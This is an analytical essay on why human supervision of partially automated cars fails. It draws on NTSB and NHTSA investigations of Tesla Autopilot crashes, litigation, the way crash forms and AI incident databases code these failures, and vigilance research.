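Autopilot in these cars could not directly detect whether the driver was watching the road. Instead, it measured torque, the slight turning force that a hand applies to the steering wheel, and warned the driver after a set time without any. On the Williston car, that time was between one and five minutes above 45 mph. At lower speeds, the car usually gave no warning. The first warning was a message on the instrument panel, followed by a chime and then a louder chime. If the driver ignored them all, the car slowed to a stop in its lane. A touch on the wheel cancelled the warnings and restarted the timer.

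The NTSB's Williston report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), records how one driver used Autopilot. He had it on for 37 minutes of a 41-minute trip. The message "Hold Steering Wheel" appeared seven times, and six times he waited for the first chime before responding, but he never waited for the second. The system detected his hands for 25 seconds, about 1 per cent of the time. Because he always responded eventually, he met the system's requirements while barely touching the wheel.

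The road was straight, and investigators calculated that the truck driver and the Tesla driver could have seen each other for about ten seconds, long enough for either to prevent the crash. They could not establish what the Tesla driver was doing instead of watching the road.

The Culver City driver was eating a bagel and drinking coffee. The NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* records that the car detected his hands for 78 seconds out of 29 minutes on Autopilot, or about 4 per cent. It detected no torque on the steering wheel in the last 3 minutes 41 seconds. It gave no hands-off warning near the end because traffic had slowed to below 25 mph, and Tesla had programmed the car to wait ten minutes before giving a warning at that speed.

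A driver may be holding the wheel when the torque reading is low, or be distracted when it is high. Tesla told the NTSB that a light touch sometimes fails to register, and the Culver City driver said he had kept a hand on the bottom of the wheel. In the last minute before the Mountain View crash, the car detected torque 57 per cent of the time, far more than on either of the other trips, but the NTSB concluded that the driver was probably distracted by a game on his phone. In 2017, the agency had already called torque a "poor surrogate" for engagement because driving is a visual task.

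Tesla tightened the system in September 2016, shortening some of the warning intervals and making Autosteer unavailable for up to an hour after three warnings. A June 2018 update added an immediate alert if the driver's hands were off the wheel when the software detected unusual lane lines, or detected neither a valid lane nor a vehicle to follow. By February 2020 the first alert came after 60 seconds at 25 mph and after 10 seconds at 90 mph. A car at 90 mph covers a quarter of a mile in 10 seconds, and the NTSB considered the alerts still too slow to prevent most crashes.

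European rules were stricter, requiring a visual warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and a sound after 30. Tesla told the NTSB that it built its European cars to comply. In the American crashes, that timing would have produced warnings in Williston, where the driver did nothing for the last 111 seconds, and in Culver City. It might have produced one in Mountain View, depending on how the hands-off periods in the last minute were spread out. It would have made no difference in Delray Beach. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, the driver there had switched on Autosteer only 9.9 seconds before impact, and the car detected no torque for the last 7.7. A warning also restores attention only if the driver looks up as well as touching the wheel, and the Williston record is reason to doubt that this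 happens.

After Williston, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers find better ways to sense a driver's engagement and alert drivers who lose it. It pointed to cameras that track the driver's head or eyes, which Cadillac was already installing. After Mountain View, it asked NHTSA to work with SAE International on a performance standard for driver monitoring, and then to require every new Level 2 car to have monitoring that met the standard. It also asked phone makers to lock distracting functions while a vehicle is moving. It asked Apple, the Mountain View driver's employer, to ban its staff from using phones while driving except in emergencies.

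### Limits on where Autopilot works

A limit on where Autopilot worked might have saved the Delray Beach driver, while better monitoring would have done little for him. Every driving automation system has an operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which its designers intend it to work. Tesla stated in its manual that Autosteer was for highways with entry and exit ramps, where no vehicle should cross the car's path. A five-mile stretch of the road in Delray Beach had 34 side roads and driveways. Drivers could still turn Autosteer on there, as they could on almost any road where it could detect lane markings.

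Tesla already had much of what it needed to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads. The Williston car used map data to classify roads and set Autopilot's maximum speed for each class. On a two-lane road with no central divider, Autopilot would go no more than 5 mph above the speed limit. On the divided highway where the driver died, it would go up to 90 mph, even though trucks could turn across that road too. The NTSB asked carmakers to use this kind of information to keep Level 2 systems off roads they were not designed for.

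Five carmakers replied with the steps they were taking. Tesla had still not formally responded by the Mountain View hearing, 882 days later (Duffy, 2020). It told NTSB investigators, however, that limits on where the system can be used "are not applicable for Level 2 driver assist systems" because the driver decides where to use them. Tesla considered Autopilot safe on both divided and undivided roads as long as the driver stayed attentive and ready to take control.

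This position has some support, as it matches the SAE definition of Level 2. Tesla also told its customers what the system could not do. The manual for the Mountain View car contained more than 50 warnings about Autopilot, owners had to accept a notice before enabling Autosteer, and a reminder to keep hands on the wheel appeared at every activation. The Culver City driver said he had not read his manual, which was not Tesla's fault.

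The NTSB said Tesla was relying on every driver to be attentive at all times and to judge correctly where to use Autopilot. Since some drivers predictably would not, the agency wrote, Tesla had created "a system designed to fail". The NTSB had also asked Tesla for any analysis of how drivers behaved with Autopilot on. Tesla's lawyer replied that there was none, and that the company formed its views from engineering experience, complaints, social media and reviews of incidents. This was a serious gap because Tesla's safety case depended on drivers paying attention.

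After the Culver City finding, Tesla also argued, in a statement quoted by Fortune (2019), that drivers using Autopilot "remain safer than those operating without assistance". This may be true, but a simple comparison of crash rates cannot establish it, because drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile whoever is steering. A reliable comparison required crash and mileage data from all manufacturers, which the NTSB had asked NHTSA to collect in 2017.

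Relations between the NTSB and Tesla had already broken down. An NTSB case page lists a letter of 12 April 2018 to Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, removing the company as a party to the Mountain View investigation. Tesla maintained that it had chosen to withdraw. A company with party status can give investigators technical help but must not publish its own account first. Tesla had publicly said that the driver was not paying attention.

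Ford's BlueCruise has both of the NTSB's safeguards, but cars using it have still been in fatal crashes. It allows hands-free driving only on highways Ford has approved, and a camera checks that the driver is facing the road. In February 2024, a Ford using BlueCruise hit a stationary car on an interstate in San Antonio, Texas, and killed the other driver. A week later, another Ford using BlueCruise killed two people beside stopped cars on an interstate in Philadelphia. Both crashes happened at night and at more than 70 mph. Police charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence.

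An NHTSA investigation found that Ford had designed the cruise control to ignore stationary objects when the car was traveling at 62 mph or more, to avoid braking for false alarms. The two crashes therefore happened on the kind of road Ford had approved for the system, but in a situation the system could not handle. A camera and a map reduce misuse, but the driver is still the only protection against a stopped car in the dark, and a driver can face forward while drunk or lost in thought.

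### The regulator changes its mind

The NTSB can only make recommendations, while NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. For several years NHTSA found none in Autopilot. It opened its first investigation in June 2016, after the Williston crash, and closed it on 19 January 2017.

That inquiry focused on whether the car should have braked. NHTSA tested a Tesla and a Mercedes on a track. The Tesla's emergency braking avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither car responded effectively to a vehicle crossing its path. All the manufacturers NHTSA contacted said they had not designed their emergency braking for that situation. Tesla's emergency braking was therefore normal for the industry, and NHTSA concluded that there was no defect.

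Some readers took the finding of no defect as a verdict on the driver. *Reliance on autonomous systems the cause of fatal Tesla crash with tractor-trailer* (2017), an article in the trucking magazine CCJ, reported that the government had again blamed the driver's inattention. But finding no defect doesn't settle how far the driver was at fault, and NHTSA had hardly examined driver monitoring, the part of the design that mattered most to the NTSB. In its Mountain View report, the NTSB complained that NHTSA had described the torque-based monitoring without evaluating whether it kept drivers engaged. NHTSA also had not measured how many drivers misused Autopilot or analysed what would happen if they kept using it on unsuitable roads.

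NHTSA's own 2016 guidance supported the wider inquiry. Under that guidance, a system may be an unreasonable safety risk if it lets a driver give up control but does not adequately allow for a distracted driver who has to take it back. Yet when the NTSB asked for a way to verify that carmakers limited their systems to suitable roads, NHTSA replied that it had no plans to develop one and would act if it saw a trend in defects. The NTSB called this approach "misguided" because it meant waiting for crashes.

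In August 2021 NHTSA opened a new investigation after Teslas on Autopilot or cruise control had repeatedly hit vehicles at emergency scenes, much as in Culver City. In June 2022 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis (EA22-002), the stage before a possible recall. This time the agency examined whether Autopilot's design encouraged drivers to stop supervising.

NHTSA examined 956 reported crashes. It set aside about half, because the data were too thin, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was not in use or not relevant. It sorted the remaining 467 into three groups:

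| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to avoid, or to hit less hard | 211 |
| The Tesla left the road where grip was poor, for example in the wet | 145 |
| The Tesla left the road after the driver had inadvertently switched off Autosteer | 111 |

Thirteen of the 211 frontal crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. The hazard had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the crashes with enough detail to tell, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those 59.

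NHTSA selected the 211 crashes because an attentive driver would have had time to respond, so an annotator who saw any one of them alone would have good grounds for coding it "human error". But when NHTSA considered the crashes together, it found that Autopilot combined a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with very permissive rules on where and how they could use it, and that this mismatch led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes. In effect, NHTSA treated a pattern of human errors as evidence of an oversight failure. The counts cannot be converted into a crash rate, because NHTSA had no matching figure for miles driven on Autopilot and Tesla's cars report crashes automatically far more often than most.

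Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, nearly every one it had sold in the United States with Autosteer. It did not accept NHTSA's analysis, but agreed to the recall to resolve the investigation. Officially, the defect was that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla sent out a software update with more prominent alerts, extra checks when a driver used Autosteer off the highway, and a suspension of Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update did not confine Autosteer to the roads it was designed for, although the NTSB had asked for this limit in 2017.

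In April 2024 NHTSA closed EA22-002 and immediately opened another inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The agency had identified 20 crashes in cars that already had the recall update. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The 20 crashes do not by themselves show that the update failed, because some crashes would happen even with a good remedy.

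In October 2025, NHTSA opened another investigation, covering about 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, the company's more capable Level 2 system. The agency was examining reports that the software had run red lights and driven on the wrong side of the road. As in Mountain View, the car allegedly made the errors, and the question is whether any driver could have intervened in time.

### Driver, company or both in court

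A Miami jury had to assign numerical shares of blame for one Autopilot crash, rather than rank its causes as the NTSB does. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot near Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction where the road ended and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the vehicle, and badly hurt her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

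McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, who then took Tesla to trial in *Benavides v. Tesla*. They argued that Tesla had sold a defective system that drivers could use on unsuitable roads, and had not adequately warned of the danger. Tesla argued that McGee alone was responsible. He was speeding and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control, and he admitted that he was looking for his phone. The company said that no car of that time would have prevented the crash.

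In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to the driver, McGee, and 33 per cent to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla therefore owed about $243 million. The percentages are a better guide than that total to how the jury ranked the causes, because punitive damages are meant to punish and deter. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, which left the award in place unless an appeal court changed it.

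Prosecutors in Los Angeles County charged the driver in a similar crash with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. In December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad's Model S, with Autopilot on, left a freeway in Gardena, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez, who were in the Honda. Riad pleaded no contest, and in June 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years' probation.

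A Tesla engineer testified that the car had detected a hand on the wheel. By Autopilot's measure, which is torque on the wheel, Riad was therefore engaged with the driving. But the car's data also showed that nobody had touched the brake in the six minutes before the crash.

In both the Key Largo and Gardena crashes, Autopilot was running as the car reached a junction, outside the conditions described in Tesla's manual. The results differ largely because the courts decided different questions. The Miami jurors could divide fault between the driver and Tesla, while the criminal court in Gardena had to decide only whether the driver was guilty. His conviction therefore does not establish how much Tesla's design contributed.

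Tesla repeated a version of its Key Largo argument about a crash in Katy, Texas, in June 2026, saying that the driver overrode the system. If so, the crash may not be a failure of supervision, because a person who has taken control is driving rather than supervising. But a driver might override the system by deliberately pressing the accelerator, pressing it by mistake for the brake, or nudging the wheel hard enough to switch off Autosteer without noticing. NHTSA counted 111 crashes of the last kind in EA22-002 and treated them as part of a design problem.

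To tell these apart, an investigator needs the car's second-by-second record of the pedals, the steering and the state of the automation. After the Williston crash, the NTSB found that nobody could verify such data without Tesla's involvement, because only Tesla had the software to retrieve and interpret them. It asked the Department of Transportation to define a standard set of data that would distinguish what the driver did from what the automation did. By February 2020 the department had not done so, and the NTSB classed its response as unacceptable.

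## How do crash and AI incident databases record these failures?

The NTSB investigates only a small fraction of road crashes. For most of the others, a police officer fills in a form, which becomes a row in a state or national database. Since 2021, manufacturers and test operators have had to report certain crashes involving automation to NHTSA. Researchers also collect news stories about harm from AI systems, including cars, and assign codes to them. A failure to supervise a car can be recorded in any of these collections, but the person coding it can choose only from that collection's categories.

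### Where the 94 per cent figure comes from

Carmakers, officials and journalists have often repeated the claim that "Ninety-four percent of car crashes are caused by driver error", as The Atlantic put it in 2018. The article suggested that automation could improve the figure. The AI Incident Database now lists the article among its reports on Tesla crashes.

The number comes from a survey in which NHTSA sent investigators to crash scenes between 2005 and 2007. The survey covered 5,470 crashes, which NHTSA weighted to represent about 2.2 million nationwide. Santokh Singh published the totals in *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2015), a short NHTSA summary.

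For each crash, investigators identified the event that made a collision imminent, such as a car crossing the centre line, and then chose a single "critical reason", the immediate reason for that event. They assigned it to a driver in 94 per cent of crashes, to a vehicle in 2 per cent and to the surroundings, such as the road or weather, in 2 per cent. It was unknown in the remaining 2 per cent. Of the reasons assigned to drivers, 41 per cent were recognition errors, including inattention and distraction, and 33 per cent were decision errors, such as driving too fast.

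Singh explained that the critical reason is often the last failure in a chain of events. Contrary to the popular version of the statistic, he wrote that NHTSA did not intend the critical reason as the cause of the crash, or as a finding that the driver, vehicle or surroundings were at fault.

Suppose an overgrown hedge partly hides the stop sign at a junction, and ten drivers a year miss the sign and crash. An investigator could reasonably give the driver's failure to notice the sign as the critical reason for all ten crashes, even though cutting the hedge might prevent eight of them. Investigators in NHTSA's survey also recorded other factors present at each crash, but the 94 per cent figure does not include them. Under this single-label coding, each crash has only one critical reason, so a high share for drivers leaves almost nothing for anyone else.

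Automation would not necessarily prevent 94 per cent of crashes. Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reanalysed crashes from the same survey in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* They estimated that cars that perceived hazards perfectly and never became incapacitated, but otherwise drove as people do, would avoid only about a third of the crashes. In January 2022 the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, called on the Department of Transportation to stop using the 94 per cent figure.

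The survey also predates partial driving automation (Level 2). The vehicle-related causes it listed were mechanical, such as problems with tyres, brakes or steering. If an investigator applied the survey's categories to the Williston crash, where neither Autopilot nor the driver responded to a crossing truck, the closest fit would probably be a recognition error by the driver. A driver who looked away while steering an ordinary car would get the same code.

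### What police forms and NHTSA's crash reports capture

Each US state designs its own police crash form, and the federal template, the *Model Minimum Uniform Crash Criteria*, is voluntary. Its fifth edition (2017) added fields for whether a vehicle had driving automation, at what level, and which level was engaged at the time of the crash. The template also has fields for the driver's actions and for distraction.

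An officer who completed all of these fields could record that a Level 2 system was on and that the driver was using a phone. An analyst could then infer that the driver had failed to supervise the system. But the officer may have only the driver's word that the automation was on or off, and the template has no field for the circumstances behind the failure, such as how long the car took to warn the driver or whether an employer had given a safety operator a second task.

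NHTSA's own reports are more specific. Under its Standing General Order of June 2021, companies have to report certain crashes if an automated system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. This window covers cases where the driver or the software switched the system off just before impact. The reports give the type of system, the speed, the injuries and a written account. They also classify the operator, for example as a consumer, a test driver in the vehicle or a remote operator, so researchers can separate crashes like the one in Tempe from crashes of privately owned Teslas. Another field records whether the vehicle was operating within its intended conditions. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep that answer and the written account confidential, and Tesla has routinely done so with its written accounts.

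The standard fields do not record where the operator was looking, what alerts they received or how their employer checked on them. Readers can therefore tell from the data that someone was supposed to be supervising, but can tell little about how well they did it or could have done it. NHTSA concluded from a long engineering investigation that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged, and nobody could have reached that conclusion by totalling the fields on these forms.

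### Specification, robustness and assurance

The AI Incident Database (AIID) began in November 2020. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) gives its size as more than 1,200 incidents. Its editors group news reports under numbered incidents, and annotators then classify many of the incidents using one or more of four main taxonomies, or sets of codes. Two of the taxonomies came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Hoffmann works.

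In the older of these, CSETv0, annotators choose from three classes of technical failure. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, a CSET policy brief, illustrate the first two with invented cases:

- **Specification:** the system pursues something subtly different from what its designer or operator intended. A navigation app, for instance, diverts drivers onto quiet roads that are empty because of an approaching wildfire.
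- **Robustness:** unusual or unexpected inputs make the system malfunction. A driverless taxi brakes hard beside a bus because it mistakes a singer's face in an advertisement for a pedestrian.
- **Assurance:** nobody can adequately monitor or control the system while it is running.

Even invented examples can leave out human supervision. In another of Arnold and Toner's cases, a chemical plant installs software that uses sensor readings to identify when the exhaust vents can safely be open. It works well for months, and the operators come to trust it. Then a windstorm disrupts several sensors, but the software still reads "safe". The operators leave the vents open, and chlorine gas escapes towards the city. Arnold and Toner present this as a robustness failure because flawed data misled the software. It could equally be an oversight failure, since the operators had come to depend on one reading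 and apparently had no independent check.

Assurance is the closest of the three classes to supervision, but its definition leaves unclear which of two readings annotators should use. The narrow reading covers only systems that a diligent person could not have monitored or controlled. The Tempe crash would then qualify only in part, because Vasquez had a clear view of Herzberg but could not have known that the software was suppressing the brakes. The broader reading also covers systems that ordinary people are unlikely to keep monitoring, so most of the Autopilot crashes would qualify too.

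On the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, the field for these three classes is titled "Causative factors within AI system". An annotator who follows that title will look for causes inside the system. Across 100 incidents, annotators recorded specification 45 times, robustness 35 times and assurance 16 times, and marked the cause as unknown or unclear 22 times. The total exceeds 100 because an incident can have more than one label.

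A separate CSETv0 field, for the level of autonomy, does refer to people. "High" means no human is involved in carrying out the system's action, "medium" means the system decides and a human oversees the resulting action, and "low" means the system only supports a human's decision. This field can show that an incident involved a human supervisor, but not that the supervision failed.

Three entries show how annotators applied these fields to supervised cars:

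| AIID entry | What happened | Type of failure | Level of autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident 8 | Uber test cars ran red lights in San Francisco | Specification, assurance | Medium |
| Incident 20 | Several Teslas crashed while using Autopilot | Specification, robustness | Medium |
| Incident 67 | A driver apparently slept while his Tesla drove on Autopilot | Specification, robustness | High |

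Incident 20 groups many unrelated crashes under a single pair of labels. Its 22 news reports include accounts of the first known death with Autopilot on, the Mountain View crash, and a North Carolina crash whose driver admitted he had been watching a film. In Mountain View the car steered out of its lane, which is plausibly a robustness failure. The North Carolina driver's inattention is a different problem, even if the software also failed to avoid the police car ahead. Annotators recorded that a human was overseeing the system but did not choose the "assurance" label.

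The sleeping driver in Incident 67 is harder to explain as a technical failure. In November 2018, California police found a Tesla travelling at 70 mph with its driver apparently asleep, and took about seven minutes to stop it. The car did not hit anything. This was arguably a specification failure, since Tesla did not intend its customers to sleep while Autopilot drove, but it is unclear what malfunction the robustness label refers to. The obvious failure was that nobody was supervising the car and it did not stop.

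The autonomy codes also conflict. Incidents 20 and 67 both involve Autopilot, which the driver was supposed to supervise. "Medium" describes that intended arrangement, while "high" describes what was happening while the driver slept. Choosing "high" accurately records that no one was supervising, but someone filtering the database for failures in supervised systems would then miss one of the clearest examples.

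Annotators labeled the AI Incident Database's *Incident 8* as "assurance," although a person was supervising each of Uber's cars. In the news reports collected there, Uber first blamed "human error" for a car that ran a red light in December 2016, but later reports traced the violations to the cars' mapping software. If the software was driving and missed the light, the person behind the wheel also failed to stop the car, so both failures occurred, though the headlines presented them as alternatives. The entry gives no reason for the assurance label, and it dates the incident to August 2014, more than two years before the events in the reports.

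The CSETv0 page describes CSET's procedures to limit mistakes: two annotators classify each incident independently, colleagues review their work, and CSET randomly checks some of the results. This may be the procedure for the newer code set, because the page's introduction calls the set the "second edition", a phrase that also appears on the AI Incident Database's page for *CSETv1_Annotator-1*. Even with these checks, annotators cannot record a cause that has no code.

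The Tempe crash is the most closely investigated case. *Incident 4*, its public page in the AI Incident Database, lists CSETv0 and GMF among the code sets applied to the crash but displays no values from either. Readers therefore cannot tell from the page whether CSET's annotators considered Uber's arrangements a failure of assurance.

### CSETv1 and GMF

The newer CSET code set, CSETv1, is mainly for deciding whether an AI system caused harm and what kind. Hoffmann explains that the underlying framework requires a direct link between the AI system's behaviour and the harm. Annotators trace this link through a "chain of harm", the series of events between the system's deployment and the result.

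A human supervisor may be part of that chain, but identifying a link does not show which failure mattered. CSETv1's autonomy field includes a middle level for systems that act while a person watches and can override them, but the public page for the Tempe crash gives only the date and a "no" for whether a particular class of intangible harm occurred.

In the third code set, Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), annotators record what an AI system was for, what technology it used and why it failed. But the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page describes these failures as "technical reasons for systemic failure". Among the failures annotators considered almost certain, the most common was "generalization failure", with 68 incidents, in which a system performed badly on cases unlike those it had learned from. "Lack of transparency", which can make a machine harder to supervise, came third with 42.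 The most common purpose of the classified systems was autonomous driving, with 37 incidents.

GMF has a useful way of handling poor evidence. Annotators can mark a cause as "known" if it almost certainly contributed, or "potential" if it only probably did, and attach the sentence from a news report that supports their choice. In the Tempe case, a careful annotator might have marked a perception failure as potential in March 2018, then changed it to known after the NTSB published the software's logs. But the same annotator would have had no obvious technical label for Uber's decision to leave one person alone in the car. The public page for Incident 20 lists GMF as applied but shows no GMF values.

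### The MIT risk taxonomy

The fourth code set comes from a taxonomy of AI risks developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It offers more ways to record a human role in an incident. A field called "entity" records whether AI, a human or something else is "presented as the main cause of the risk". The human option covers actions such as choosing poor training data, designing a system for malicious ends or using it improperly. Another field classifies each incident under one of 23 risk types, including "overreliance and unsafe use".

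That type would suit many Autopilot crashes. Its definition covers trust in or reliance on AI that leads to inappropriate expectations of it, and harm from inappropriate use in critical situations. The NTSB named overreliance on automation in its causal statement for each of the four Tesla crashes it investigated. But the category describes the user's behaviour. A case in which a company rarely checks its operators' cameras might fit better under "governance failure", although that definition is about regulation and oversight that do not keep pace with AI development.

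The database uses software to assign these codes. The software gave Incidents 4, 8 and 20 the same codes, listing the type of risk as "lack of capability or robustness", the main cause as AI and the harm as unintentional. It coded two other fatal Tesla crashes the same way.

*Incident 105* in the AI Incident Database is a crash in California in August 2019, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a pickup and killed a 15-year-old boy. According to the one-sentence description, neither Autopilot nor the driver slowed the car until seconds before the crash, but the entity field records only the machine.

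The Delray Beach crash is Incident 230 in the AI Incident Database. The entry lists AI as the main cause, while the NTSB's causal statement covers Tesla and NHTSA as well as both drivers. The entry contains only one news report, from 2019, so it does not include the NTSB's conclusions from the following year.

MIT's researchers wrote the entity definition to classify descriptions of risk, and its examples are sentences from documents about AI in general. Because the definition uses the word "presented", the result may depend on how journalists described the event when software applies the definition to a crash. Of the 25 reports attached to Incident 4, the Tempe crash, six have headlines about the operator streaming television, while others attribute the crash to a software bug. Twenty-two date from 2018, before the NTSB had published its findings about Uber's management. The software could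 choose only one main cause, so it could not record both the operator and the car.

The Tempe entry also lists the failure as "post-deployment", which MIT defines as the stage when end users, rather than only developers, are using the product. Uber was still developing the car and had an employee aboard to catch its mistakes, so the crash is at best a borderline example. Someone reading only this code could mistake a badly supervised test for the failure of a finished product.

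Totals from the AI Incident Database suggest that it rarely uses the categories closest to supervision. Its *MIT* page covers 988 incidents and lists the main cause as AI in 699, human in 281 and something else in 8. The five largest areas of risk account for 948 incidents, which leaves at most 40, or about 4 per cent, for the other two areas, one of which contains overreliance. "Lack of capability or robustness" alone has 253. Some of those 253 may involve supervisors who missed an error, but the codes do not separate them from incidents in which nobody was supervising.

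Many of the 281 incidents that the software attributed to a human cause may involve people who deliberately used AI to do harm, rather than people who supervised it poorly. Malicious use, such as fraud and disinformation, is the largest area of risk, with 283 incidents, but the published totals do not show how many incidents are in both groups.

### Lost in opposite directions

A failure of supervision can therefore be hidden under human error in crash records and under technical failure in AI records. The contrast is sharpest for the Tempe crash, where the NTSB's causal statement names people and organisations but not the software's failure to recognise a pedestrian, while the MIT coding names only the AI as the main cause. A full account of the crash needs the human and organisational causes as well as the software failure.

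This is partly because the collections serve different purposes. Road-safety agencies have long studied drivers, and their forms reflect what an officer can observe at the roadside. The AIID exists to help people learn from AI failures, and an engineer searching it for weaknesses in pedestrian detection would want to find the Tempe crash under a technical heading. Problems arise when someone adds up the codes and treats the totals as evidence of what causes harm in general. A count of critical reasons can seem to support replacing drivers with automation, while a count of AI failures can seem to support better software. Neither count would draw attention to whether anyone could reliably supervise the system.

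AI databases do not always favour the technical explanation. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a separate monitor that uses AI to write its entries. In August 2026 it recorded a Tesla driver in Israel filmed asleep while the car drove on. *Tesla Driver Sleeps While Car Continues on Autopilot* (OECD, 2026) begins its explanation with the driver's misuse of the system. CSET's annotators had coded a very similar event, Incident 67, as two kinds of technical failure.

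### A category for failed human oversight

In October 2025 Hoffmann proposed a classification that does include human oversight. It has six "mechanisms of harm", three intentional and three not:

| Mechanism | What produces the harm |
|---|---|
| Harm by design | A developer builds an AI system for a harmful purpose |
| AI misuse | A user turns a system to harm against its developer's intentions |
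| Attacks on AI systems | A cyberattack changes how a system behaves or stops it working |
| AI failures | A system makes an error, malfunctions or produces biased results |
| Failures of human oversight | People and machines working as a team fail to prevent the harm |
| Integration harm | A working system has unintended effects in the setting where someone deploys it |

One of Hoffmann's examples of failed oversight comes from an English test that immigrants to Britain took for their visas. The testing company used voice recognition to detect people who had sat the test for someone else, and declared a result invalid only if two employees agreed. Over three years the software flagged 97 per cent of recordings as suspicious. The reviewers declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid and the rest questionable, and the British government cancelled visas based on these results. Hoffmann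 suggests that the reviewers gave too much weight to the software's output. She also points out that nobody had examined the decisions as a group, which would have exposed the implausibly high share of flagged recordings.

Her second example, which involves outside pressure, is NarxCare, an American tool that gives doctors a score for each patient's risk of misusing opioids. In many states doctors have to consult it before prescribing controlled drugs, and in some states police can see the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear losing their licences may follow a score even when they think it is wrong. Retraining them to pay closer attention would not solve this, because they may already know the patient needs the drug.

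Both examples support treating oversight as an arrangement rather than only an individual's vigilance. But Hoffmann's category does not separate flaws in the arrangement from an individual's lapses. An annotator could use it for a reviewer who ignored clear evidence, an employer who gave that reviewer no training, or a law that discouraged her from disagreeing with the machine. For the Tempe crash, it would cover both Vasquez's inattention and Uber's failure to check on her, without showing how much each contributed.

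To develop the mechanisms, Hoffmann first looked for repeated patterns in how harm occurred across more than 200 incidents that CSET had already studied in depth. These incidents were not randomly selected, and the database had grown by over half since CSET began the work in 2023, so she tested the six mechanisms on a new random sample of 200.

In that sample, 89 incidents, or about 45 per cent, involved AI failures. In another 48, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary system or built one for a harmful purpose. The number of oversight failures appears only in a bar chart, but it must be well below 89, because she describes AI failures as "by far the dominant cause of harm". An incident could have several mechanisms, so some may count as both AI failures and oversight failures.

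The sample was drawn at random from the database, but the database depends on what journalists choose to report. Hoffmann warns that this favours dramatic events and may leave out less visible kinds of harm. Oversight failures could be underreported for the same reason, because a reporter can see that a car hit something long before anyone learns how its operator was trained. Hoffmann also did the coding herself and does not report how often a second person would have agreed.

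She uses driver-assistance crashes as examples of both AI failure and failed oversight, which is consistent with her method because she notes that poor model performance and poor oversight can occur together. To support her argument about oversight, she cites NHTSA's finding that Autopilot often handed control back less than a second before impact, too late for the driver to respond. The late handover is a weakness in the design, but the driver may have had more than a second to act, because a Level 2 driver is supposed to be watching already. In many of the crashes that NHTSA analysed, the hazard had been visible for several seconds.

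Hoffmann also recommends different remedies under her two headings. For AI failures, she concludes that testing and risk management are either inadequate or too rarely used, assuming that people used the systems as their developers instructed. Many of the Autopilot drivers had not. For failed oversight, she recommends designing controls around people's limited attention and reaction times. An annotator who coded the Autopilot crashes only as AI failures would direct readers to testing and risk management and leave out the design of controls.

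## Can people reliably watch over automation that rarely fails?

Hoffmann recommends designing controls around people's limited attention, which requires knowing what the limits are. Since the Second World War, psychologists have studied people who watch machines and have found several ways their monitoring can fail. These failures differ in how much the supervisor could have done about them and in what would have helped.

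### Vigilance decrement

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to learn why British airmen were missing German submarines on their airborne radar. In a laboratory test now named after him, a volunteer watches a pointer move round a dial in equal steps and reports the occasional double step. Volunteers detect fewer double steps as the session goes on. This decline, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement, is clear after the first half-hour.

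Researchers still disagree about what declines. A pharmacy technician watching tablets on a screen might become worse at telling a wrong tablet from a right one, which is a loss of sensitivity. She might see the difference as well as before but want to be surer before she stops the line, which is a stricter response criterion. Or she might look away or daydream and notice nothing for a while. False alarms help to distinguish the first two. A technician with a stricter criterion stops the line for fewer good tablets as well as fewer bad ones, while one who has lost sensitivity misses more bad tablets with no drop in false alarms.

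Klein and Feltmate (2025) review some 75 years of this research in *The vigilance decrement*. They conclude that people often adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a signal during a watch. They also conclude that some reported losses of sensitivity are artefacts, because the volunteers made too few false alarms for that number to fall further, or because they had stopped attending for a time. But they think it would be wrong to dismiss every such loss.

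The stricter criterion matters for automation that rarely fails because it seems to depend on how often people expect a target. In a 1969 experiment, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed volunteers a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report when one was slightly larger. A larger disk appeared in 2 to 36 per cent of the rows, depending on the group. When larger disks were rarer, volunteers detected a smaller share of them and raised fewer false alarms. An analysis of 30 other studies suggests that this is partly because people at first overestimate how often a target will appear, then respond less as they learn how rare it is. A supervisor who has hardly ever seen the machine fail may be making the same adjustment, which is reasonable as long as the machine keeps working.

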